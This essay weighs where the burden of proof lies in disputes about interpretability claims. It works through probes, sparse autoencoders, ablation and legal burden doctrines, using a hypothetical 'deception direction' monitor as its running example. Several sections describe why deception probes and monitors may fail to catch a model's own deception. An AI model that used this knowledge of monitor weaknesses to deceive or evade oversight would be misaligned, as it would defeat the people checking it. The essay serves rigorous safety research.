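# Where the burden of proof should sit in disputes about AI model internals

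## Claims about model internals and what a burden of proof is

Large language models are neural networks, which are programs that turn text into long lists of numbers, transform those numbers layer by layer, and produce new text. Nobody writes the rules for doing this. Developers design a training process that sets the model's internal values, and the resulting model can work very well without anyone knowing how. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. They report concepts, plans and signs of dishonesty inside models, and other researchers dispute many of these reports. Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove what, and how much proof is enough. This matters outside the field because developers may want to rely on such findings when they argue that a model is safe to use.

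Suppose a research team claims that a direction in a model's activations "represents deception". The team says the model's internal state moves along this direction when the model is about to deceive someone, so a monitor could watch for it. A critic replies that nobody has shown that models store deception as a direction at all. Both may be right, since the team may have excellent detection figures and the critic may have found an unproven premise. Whether anyone should rely on the claim in the meantime depends on which side must provide more evidence.

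### Activations, features and directions

An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as a token (a word or part of a word). A list of a thousand numbers marks a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of numbers that an activation can contain to varying degrees. Researchers measure how much of the pattern an activation contains by multiplying the activation by the direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

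A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a sentence being in French or a speaker lying. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They warned against settling on this definition too early. Three years later, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still listed the lack of a satisfying definition among the field's open questions in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers. So when a team says it has found "the deception feature", the meaning of that claim is partly unsettled.

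The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent features as directions. If two features have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, the sum of the directions scaled by their strengths. The standard example uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result near "queen". Only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so the features may be complicated functions of the text. Elhage and colleagues thought the hypothesis plausible partly because linear operations make up most of a network's computation. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some features, and the strong form covers all of them.

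A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and models may need many more features than that. In superposition, the proposed solution, a network gives features directions that are almost at right angles. This causes some interference, so when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. The interference does little harm if features are sparse, that is, rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover it. When five features had to fit into two numbers and all five were often active, a network kept only the two most important. Once the features became sparse, it stored more of them, at overlapping angles. This happened only in networks that included a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The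 effect is clear in these small networks, but Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones. If superposition does carry over, a direction for deception would overlap with others, perhaps those for fiction or for negation, and a measurement along it would pick up a little of each.

### Sparse autoencoders

If directions overlap and outnumber the dimensions, researchers need a method that can find more directions than there are numbers in the activation. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best known. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In its plain form it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

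Encoder: f = ReLU(E h + b)

Decoder: ĥ = D f + c

Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

The encoder computes f, a list of how active each of the k dictionary entries is. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and the decoder adds them up, weighted by f, to get the reconstruction ĥ. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity in f and is scaled by λ, a weight the researchers choose. Training adjusts E, D, b and c.

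In an example small enough to work by hand, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The rows of E are the same three directions, every entry of b is −0.2, and c is zero. For the activation h = (3, 1), the encoder's products are 3, 1 and −2.6. Subtracting 0.2 from each and setting the negative result to zero gives f = (2.8, 0.8, 0), so the reconstruction is (2.8, 0.8). The squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.36 and the loss is 0.44.

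Switching off only the second entry raises the error to 1.04 and lowers the penalty to 0.28, so the loss rises to 1.32. But when λ is above 1.2, the version without the second entry has the lower loss, and training would favour dropping it. The number of features an SAE finds therefore depends partly on the value someone chose for λ.

The method also assumes the linear representation hypothesis. An SAE returns a list of directions whatever the model does internally, so finding them cannot show that the model uses them. Sharkey and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of the method, along with the assumption that sparser descriptions are easier to understand. Many authors call a dictionary entry a "latent" to distinguish it from the feature it may or may not match.

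### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest evidence for the team's claim is a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept out of activations. The team gathers transcripts, labels each one honest or deceptive, records the model's activations h, and fits weights w, one for each number in h. The score is s = w·h + b, where b is a constant, and a high score counts as deceptive. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and unspoken deception, used essentially this method at six layers of an otherwise unmodified model, with falsehoods labelled +1. A "deception direction" is usually the direction formed by the weights w. Researchers can also compute the score at each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did so for pairs of transcripts that differed only in the persona set by the system prompt, the standing instructions a model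 receives, so the words being scored could not cause a difference in score.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random deceptive case above a random honest one; guessing gives 0.5. Yet when the alarm threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the same probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. (The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.) More important for the team's claim, the deceptive runs came from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the recorded transcripts. The probe therefore found a signal in a model that was reading deception, which doesn't establish that it would find one in a model that was deceiving. Sharkey and colleagues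 expect it to be hard to separate features that recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it. They reasonably add that a monitor that flags both may still be useful, but that usefulness wouldn't show that the probe had found a representation of the model's own deception.

A probe detects a correlation between a model's activations and a property. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites earlier work by Hewitt and Liang for the point that high accuracy is not enough to show that the model already represents the property. A classifier with thousands of numbers to choose from can also reach high accuracy by using accidental patterns in the dataset.

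The labels used to test a deception detector may also be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to accomplish some outcome. Smith and colleagues compare a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice to an opossum playing dead, because its behaviour is a conditioned response, with no sign that it is trying to make Alice believe anything. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. It is also doubtful whether a model told to play a deceitful character is being strategically deceptive. Some prompts seem to change what a model takes to be true, in which case its apparent lie may be honest. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, conclude that the field lacks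 the confidently labelled examples needed for a fair test of a detector. Even a probe that matches doubtful labels perfectly may therefore not be detecting deception.

Interventions go further by deliberately changing an activation to see whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the activation h, so the model continues from h + αd. Ablation removes part of the activation. For example, researchers remove a set of SAE features by subtracting their contributions, fᵢdᵢ, from h. Patching replaces an activation with one from another input. If researchers patch activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" and the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched activations carry information that distinguishes the two inputs.

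Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used ablation to test whether the features a probe reads also drive a model's answers. They applied a published truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to answer deceptively, and broke the probe's direction into SAE features. They then ranked the features twice, by alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between True and False responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The random set is a null control, a comparison built like the real test but without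 the thing being tested. On statements held back from the ranking, the gap was smaller, with 12.2% of answers changed by features high on both lists and 8.5% by those high only on the probe's list, while random features stayed at 1%. The study is small and covers one model and one task, but in it much of what the probe read had little to do with what drove the answers.

The same experiment exposes a weakness of interventions. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features moved 86 answers from True to False and only four the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The ablation had tilted the model towards "False" rather than making it honest. Someone who looked only at the share of changed answers could have concluded that the features controlled deception. An intervention can show that a direction affects the output without showing what the direction represents. It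 can also push a model into states that never occur in normal use, where its behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the model still gave a valid True or False answer.

The last kind of evidence is a readability score. Researchers, or another AI model, look at the texts on which a feature is most active and write a short description, such as "statements meant to mislead". Someone else then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the success rate is the score. A good score shows that the description fits what switches the feature on, but it doesn't measure what the feature does once it is active. There is also reason to doubt the description itself. Sharkey and colleagues report that this method often yields plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions, and that annotators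 gave the same directions in one language model very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers often defend an explanation of a model's internals as "faithful". The word has at least three meanings, and evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for another.

Sometimes "faithful" means accurate reconstruction. Tiwari and colleagues write that their SAE "faithfully represents" the activations because its reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction. High similarity can guarantee little, as the hand-worked example shows. With its second entry switched off, the toy SAE turns (3, 1) into (2.8, 0), and the cosine similarity is still about 0.95. If the second number carried the information about deception, the reconstruction has lost all of it despite the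 high similarity.

A more demanding test is whether the model gives the same output when researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction. They let the model run on and measure how much worse it performs. The loss can be large. In results that Sharkey and colleagues cite, GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million entries inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers who study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one task, use "faithfulness" in a similar sense, for how closely a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. A circuit's score depends on how they intervene on the network, and a circuit can match the network on average over a dataset but do badly on individual inputs.

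Neither test shows whether the explanation describes the computation that the model performs, which is faithfulness in the strict sense. Two procedures can give the same answers by different routes. A person would do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by adding and carrying, but researchers found that a small network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves. The explanation that the network carries digits could predict every answer correctly and still be false. Faithfulness is harder still to establish with SAEs, because they describe the activations that go into and come out of a mechanism, while the mechanism itself is in the network's weights. For the team with the deception direction, good reconstruction figures would support a modest claim about the dictionary, but the claim that the model uses this direction to deceive needs evidence of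 faithfulness in the strict sense.

### Burden, standard and default

None of the evidence so far is conclusive, and the law has developed rules for deciding who wins when that happens. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents in Maryland had challenged a school district's plan for their disabled son, and the statute did not specify which side had the burden of proof. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court placed the burden on the district instead, the same judge, whose view of the evidence had hardly changed, called it evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden on the side seeking relief, which in this case was the parents.

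The Court distinguished two duties that are both called the burden of proof. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence at a given point in the proceedings. The burden of persuasion decides who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. In disputes about models, "burden of proof" covers both duties. Whoever bears it must supply evidence for a position and loses the point if the evidence does not come. Courts need such a rule because they do not investigate for themselves. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* explains that the rule divides up the work of presenting evidence, and that a plaintiff who bears the burden loses if nobody introduces any. Readers of an interpretability paper are in much the same position as the judge, since few of them will rerun the experiments.

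The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and it is separate from the burden of proof. An ordinary civil claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. People can agree that the team bears the burden and still disagree about whether a probe with a null control meets it.

The default is what people assume while neither side has met its burden. Courts generally leave things as they are, on the reasoning that whoever wants a change should bear the risk of failing to justify it. They make exceptions, for instance when the facts lie mainly within the other side's knowledge, though the Court stressed that this exception has many qualifications. In the deception case, the default could be that the direction does not represent deception, or that the question is open. These defaults differ because treating an unproven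 claim as false is a mistake in reasoning, even where it is a sensible rule for action. The Court also remarked that the evidence is exactly balanced in very few cases, so the burden of persuasion seldom decides the outcome in litigation. It is likely to decide more disputes about model internals, where the crucial experiment often does not exist yet.

Part of a burden can also shift during a dispute. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine*, a 1981 case about an employee who alleged sex discrimination after her dismissal, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the employee must first make a prima facie case, which means presenting enough evidence to support her claim if nobody answers it. The Court called this burden "not onerous". The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason. It need not prove that this was the real reason, but its explanation must be clear and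 reasonably specific. If the employer does so, the employee must persuade the court that she was discriminated against, a duty she has had from the start. Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* of the federal rules of evidence, a presumption likewise shifts the duty to produce evidence but not the duty to persuade.

On this pattern, the team makes its first case with evidence such as a probe that works on new data and an ablation that has more effect than ablating random directions. The critic must then point to something specific, perhaps that every deceptive transcript in the training set involved role-play, but does not have to prove that the probe detects role-play. The team must then test the probe on deception without role-play, and if it cannot, the claim fails for now. The analogy is limited because science has no judge and no closing date, and different readers may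 set different standards for the same claim.

### Undercutting and rebutting objections

A critic's evidence can count against a claim in two ways. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished them in his work on defeasible reasoning, in which a good argument supports its conclusion but later information can remove that support. *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of someone who has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that not all of them are. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may be right by accident, but Herbert's statement no longer supports the conclusion that some swans aren't white. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think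 that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true.

The role-play objection is undercutting. If it holds, the probe's accuracy is no longer a reason to believe in a deception direction, though one may still exist. To rebut the claim, the critic would need evidence against the direction itself. For example, researchers might remove the direction and find that the model deceives exactly as before. That would count against the claim that the model uses the direction, although the team could reply that networks sometimes have backup components that take over. The critic could also show that deception about different subjects is represented along different directions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a similar hypothesis about truth, on which there is no single universal direction but a range from general to domain-specific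 ones. If this were true of deception, the team could keep a narrower claim about the kind of deception it had tested.

After a successful undercutting objection, the original evidence no longer counts and the default applies again. A rebuttal provides evidence against the claim. If that evidence is as strong as the original evidence, Pollock recommends withholding belief, as one would if two equally reliable people came into a windowless room and disagreed about whether it was raining outside. If it is stronger, there is reason to believe that the claim is false.

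An undercutting objection needs support of its own. Simon's remark undercuts Herbert's testimony because Simon is reliable, and if he turned out not to be, the testimony would count again. A critic who says only that "nobody has shown that models store deception as a direction" has pointed to a missing proof but has not yet given a reason to think that this probe misleads. The gap is serious if the team's argument depends on that premise. If the team claims only that its probe flags deceptive transcripts, the argument may not need the premise, in which case the objection fails.

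## The view that whoever makes the claim must prove it

On one view, a team that makes a claim about a model's internals must supply both the evidence and the premises that connect the evidence to the claim. Until it does, nobody has to accept the claim, and a critic only has to point out that the proof is missing.

The best argument for this view is that explanations of a network are easy to produce and hard to rule out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible sub-network and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They could read each of these as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. If the network computes XOR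 in one particular way, nearly all of these explanations are false even though they all passed the test, and a critic could not realistically refute them one at a time.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a similar problem in three small language models. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a simpler question switched the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, for instance from Scar to Simba in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of those cases, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 neurons could each cause the switch alone. A researcher who claims to have found "the" neurons responsible for a behavior therefore needs more evidence than a successful intervention.

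The team can also supply the evidence more easily. It chose the layer, the prompts and the measure, knows which other choices it tried, and has the code and the activations. Like the parents in *Schaffer*, it is the side that wants a change, in this case to what other people believe.

### Validation and identification

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) turned this view into a rule for papers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the mechanisms inside models. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification." A validation result fits the claim, such as an ablation that changes the model's answers. In statistics and econometrics, a causal effect is identified if the data, together with stated assumptions, rule out the rival accounts of it. Suppose people who take a training course later earn more. The course may have helped them, or the people who signed up may have been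 more ambitious to begin with. The earnings figures fit both accounts, and more figures of the same kind won't show which is right. An economist needs a further condition, such as a lottery having decided who got a place.

Economists who claim a causal effect normally name their identification strategy at the start of the paper and state the conditions it depends on. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to adopt this habit of stating assumptions, but not any particular econometric method. They admit that the habit has not ended disputes about identification in economics. They go too far in calling disclosure a logical requirement of any causal claim, since a claim can be true, and its evidence good, even if its author lists no assumptions. But readers then cannot check the step from the evidence to the claim.

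Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how large that step can be. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing the same 12 had nearly the same effect on ten new questions. Yavuz then replaced their values with the values they took on other capital questions, and the model's preference barely moved. The neurons had almost the same activation whatever the question was. Zeroing them had removed a near-constant signal that the model depends on, and there was no sign that it had removed information about any particular capital. A researcher who had only the zeroing results might well have claimed that these neurons carry the model's knowledge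 of capitals.

The table lists the assumptions that, according to Lin and Liu, researchers make when they draw causal conclusions from four common methods. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether swapping internal states between inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

| Method | What researchers usually report | What the causal claim also assumes |
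|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | How much the output changes | The patched parts include every causal route to the behaviour; patching opens no dormant route; the measure captures the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | How behaviour changes when they steer with a feature | The dictionary matches the model's own features; these do not split into smaller ones; each stands for one concept; none that matters is missing |
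| Causal abstraction | How often swaps have the predicted effect | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention; the search found a real match and not a statistical accident |
| Probing with ablation | How much removing the concept changes behaviour | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept |

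Some of these assumptions have already failed. Researchers later found that patching can work through a dormant pathway, and that larger SAEs contain features missing from smaller ones. Anthropic's researchers have similarly worried, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, that measuring a metric rigorously doesn't help if it doesn't track the property of interest.

### How often researchers state their assumptions

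To show that the problem is common, Lin and Liu audited ten papers chosen to cover the main methods and several well-known venues. One person coded all ten. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions in part. None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted the causal claim. Five offered a validation metric as causal support without separating it from identification, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation and identification separate.

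The missing section is the least informative of these results, because the field has no convention of writing one. Four of the ten papers stated no assumptions at all, which is more informative. But the papers were chosen deliberately, so they cannot show how common this is.

In a second audit, two coders separately assessed 30 papers, seeing only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section, but abstracts cannot show what the main text contains, so this finding is little evidence about disclosure in the full papers. Agreement between the coders was also uneven. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.56 for the kind of claim in the abstract, 0.52 for whether a test could refute it, 0.43 for whether a metric replaced identification, and 0.26 for whether the authors disclosed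 assumptions. A metric replaced identification in 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, since clearly stated assumptions would have been easy to code. They may be right, but if both coders had agreed that the assumptions were missing, that would have supported the case too, so the low agreement shouldn't count for much. The ten-paper audit is better evidence, and it supports the modest conclusion that some of the field's prominent causal claims rest on unstated assumptions.

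### The disclosure rule applied to deception

Lin and Liu's rule has five parts. Authors state in the abstract whether their claim is about causes or only about association. If it is about causes, they name the identification strategy. In a numbered section they list their assumptions, explain why each is plausible, and give the evidence for it. For each core assumption they provide a test, an analysis of what changes if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. Finally, they discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions failed. (The abstract of their own paper is more lenient and asks authors to stress only one assumption.)

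If the team with the deception direction followed this rule, its abstract might state that removing the direction makes the model deceive less, and cite as evidence an ablation with random directions as a null control. The team would also need to list at least three assumptions: that the ablation removes everything the model represents about deceiving, that it changes behaviour by removing that information rather than through a side effect, and that the transcripts labelled deceptive contain real deception rather than acting.

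The team could check whether the ablation was complete by training a new probe on the altered activations. If that probe still picked out deceptive transcripts, some of the information had survived. To look for side effects, the team could count the answers that changed in each direction, which is how Tiwari and colleagues found that their ablation had biased the model towards "False". It could check the labels with transcripts that involve no role-play. The team would also have to say in advance which claims it would give up if a check failed. If the ablation worked through a side effect, the team would have shown only that the direction affects answers, and would have no finding about deception. If the transcripts contained only acting, the claim would cover only pretended deception.

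The rule applies only to causal claims, which leaves many claims exempt. A team that writes "scores along this direction predict which transcripts people label deceptive" does not have to meet it. That seems right for a scientific paper, since a weaker claim needs less support. But a company could install the same detector based on the weaker claim and then treat the absence of a flag as a sign that the model is honest. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers the team's original wording, that the direction "represents" deception.

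### Matching the wording to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, address that question using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions. The lowest level, association, concerns whether two things occur together. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing one changes the other. The highest, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

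The running example is refusal, meaning that a model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the change affects refusal under the conditions they tested. They cannot call what they changed *the* refusal mechanism or assume that the result holds for new kinds of attack. A counterfactual claim would be that a certain change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which an attack succeeded.

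Counterfactual claims look easier to test in a model than in a person, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. Joshi and colleagues reply that the researcher must also decide what to hold fixed. To test a claim about deception, the researcher would have to know that the change puts the model in the state it would have been in without the intention to deceive, rather than in a damaged state.

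The same gap appears in steering. If adding a direction to the activations reliably makes a model more honest, researchers have found a way to control its honesty. To say that the model has an honesty variable, they also need to show that the direction doesn't mix several concepts and that it works the same way as the model's own computation. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect carries over to other kinds of text. They also argue that identification matters even when a method works. Edits to a model can fail when someone rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new data, so it helps to know which condition the success depended on.

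Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often researchers overstate their evidence. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the wording of each with the method behind it. The wording was stronger than the method supports in 53.5% of cases, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" are not counted as overstatement. The share was 41.9% when the same model rated the same claims again with one fixed prompt, so the uncertainty is wider than the first two figures suggest. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's rating. Joshi and colleagues say the result does not show that the findings are unreliable.

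Joshi and colleagues' instructions for rating claims give "This feature represents the concept of deception" as an example of the strongest kind of claim. On that reading, the deception team needs far more evidence than a probe and an ablation. But the instructions also put "encodes" at the top level, while the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer to authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. If specialists in causal language use such a word inconsistently, the team and its critic can easily disagree about the burden of proof because they disagree about what the claim means. The team should therefore say what it means by "represents" before anyone decides what it has to prove.

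### Claims that could turn out to be wrong

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set out three criteria for interpretability claims. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning some test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, which for them means that the same mechanism appears across repeated runs and changed inputs. And it should predict how the model will behave in cases people haven't examined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also make falsifiable explanations part of their definition of mechanistic interpretability.

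Lee and colleagues illustrate the criteria with a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that produces the masculine form may then respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Both readings fit all the data, no matter how often the experiment is repeated. Telling them apart requires an example of a female doctor or of a man in another job.

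None of the four families of methods that Lee and colleagues rate meets all three criteria. They rate probing as reproducible but only "maybe" falsifiable and predictive. SAEs also get "maybe" for those two but fail on reproducibility. They rate concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from concepts that experts have labelled, as falsifiable but not predictive. Attention maps, which show which words a model draws on, fail on all three. Lee and colleagues give no scoring procedure, so the ratings are an informed opinion. The criteria also fit single claims better than whole methods, because one probing paper may make a sharp prediction and the next may make none.

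Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested one such prediction. If an attention head (a component that moves information between words) carries the instruction to add, then copying its activation into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, removing a set of five heads damaged its arithmetic with clock times, and a simple probe could read the type of task from them. Restoring the activation of the most important head repaired 82% of the damage. These results would usually count as strong evidence that the head carries the instruction. But when Quirke copied that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, and it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head was therefore carrying something about the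 context in general. Quirke concludes only that these heads failed the test, not that no component carries such an instruction.

### Whether anyone could meet the demand

The obvious objection to putting the whole burden on the claimant is that nobody could meet it. Several of the assumptions in Lin and Liu's list are universal statements. To prove that a circuit includes every causal route to a behaviour, a team would have to examine every possible route outside it. Yavuz could test every subset of a set of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096, but a set of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets.

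Some assumptions raise a problem of principle. In causal abstraction, researchers translate activations into the variables of an algorithm, and they usually allow only linear translations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. With such translations, untrained language models with random weights scored 100% on the standard test of whether they implement an algorithm for a grammatical task. The test is therefore meaningful only if researchers first assume something about how models store information, so it cannot prove that assumption.

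Lawyers call a requirement to prove the unprovable a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. One remedy is to move the burden to the other side. That doesn't help much here, because the critic would then have to prove that the model does *not* store deception in the assumed way, which may be just as hard.

The objection defeats the demand that a team prove every premise. It is much weaker against Lin and Liu's rule, which requires a team to give reasons and evidence for each core assumption and to state what would count against it. A team can do all of that for an assumption it cannot prove. Its conclusion is then conditional: if the model stores deception as a direction, and the ablation removed nothing else, then this direction drives the behaviour. That is a weaker claim, and readers who doubt either condition can reasonably set it aside.

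### What disclosure settles

Economics provides an example of what happens after researchers disclose their assumptions. Suppose researchers want to know whether economic slumps cause civil wars. They can't simply compare the two, because wars also cause slumps. But they can use rainfall, because poor rainfall ruins harvests and causes slumps, while war doesn't affect rainfall. If rainfall affects war only through the economy, they can use its effect on war to infer the effect of slumps. This assumption is called the exclusion restriction, and scholars usually defend it by arguing that it is plausible. Other scholars have used weather in the same way to study quite different causes. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon pointed out that each of these studies gives a reason to doubt the assumption in the others, because it describes another route by which weather might affect the outcome. A review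 of 289 studies found 194 possible violations of the exclusion restriction.

Disclosure had not prevented any of this and had only moved the dispute from the effect to the assumption, but the dispute became easier to settle. Because the studies all depended on one known condition, a single critic could collect evidence against it from existing work. A critic of the deception probe would benefit in the same way if the team wrote down "our deceptive transcripts involve no acting", because anyone with the transcripts could check that claim.

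But authors can only disclose the assumptions they think of. Someone who had run Yavuz's first tests on the capital-city neurons might not have considered that the neurons' activations hardly varied, and would have filed a list that looked complete but left this out. Lin and Liu worry that such lists will become boilerplate and ask reviewers to look for substance. The rule also provides no default for an assumption that neither side can prove or refute. The team may write "we assume that the model stores deception as a direction", give its reasons, and name a finding that would change its mind, and the critic may still find the reasons weak. Both have then done everything the rule requires, but they still disagree about whether anyone should work from the assumption in the meantime.

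## The view that a young field may work from unproven assumptions

On a second view, interpretability researchers may assume that models store concepts as directions, and that only a few of these directions are active at once, without defending those premises before every study. The field is young, and nobody can yet prove its basic premises. A critic who wants researchers to drop an assumption must show that it misleads them.

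### Why a new science cannot begin with proof

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) defends this way of working by citing examples from older sciences. People saw cells under a microscope long before doctors could count white blood cells. Chemists knew that each element has its own pattern of spectral lines long before Niels Bohr used those lines to work out how electrons behave in an atom. In each case, the discovery was a striking observation, and exact measurement came much later.

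A mature science can often settle a question with one number because it has few serious possible answers. Olah and Jermyn give the example of a gravitational-wave experiment that tests general relativity against one named rival. But a physicist in the 1800s who compared every known explanation of why the Sun shines would have missed the right one, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions. Interpretability is closer to the second case. They write that it is still an open question whether it makes sense to think of a model in terms of features at all.

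Claimants in a young field may struggle to state and defend their assumptions well, because that requires some idea of the alternatives. This is a problem for the view that they must do so. Sometimes researchers can test an assumption only by building on it. For example, they had to train SAEs of several sizes before they could see that larger dictionaries contain features missing from smaller ones, which is evidence against the assumption that a dictionary is complete. If they had had to prove completeness first, they would never have found that evidence.

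In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) points out that people once mocked neural networks as a dead end, that generating text was a niche topic, and that reinforcement learning was deeply unfashionable until 2022. Potts therefore thinks it wiser to proceed claim by claim than to dismiss whole areas. The examples are all of areas that recovered, so they can't show how often a dismissal turns out to be right. But the advice doesn't depend on them, because a critic who judges one claim at a time can still reject every bad one, and gives up only the option of rejecting them all at once.

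### Patterns too detailed to be chance

If researchers don't have to start from proven premises, they need a way to tell a discovery from an illusion. Olah and Jermyn suggest looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations that cannot come from the instrument or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody understands what. Unlike a test of statistical significance, which checks one hypothesis against chance, this approach relies on a pattern that nobody predicted and that is too intricate to be due to chance.

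Supporters of this view argue that some findings are too orderly to be errors or noise. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells. A lens flare can distort an image, but it cannot produce rows of little chambers. Another example is the curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, whose connections form a pattern far too orderly to be noise. Such findings hold even if they were cherry-picked, since the cells would still have been there if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and reported none of them.

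Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that this can go wrong. Saliency maps, which are images meant to show what a network attended to in a picture, often look highly structured, but most of the structure comes from the picture. The same could be true of SAE features. The texts that activate a feature were written by people and are full of recurring topics, so any apparent structure may come more from the texts than from the model. Researchers can check this by running the same method on a network with random weights. Summary statistics can also be misleading. Anthropic's team once tried a new sparsity penalty for SAEs that looked promising by those measures, and realised the mistake only after reading the features themselves.

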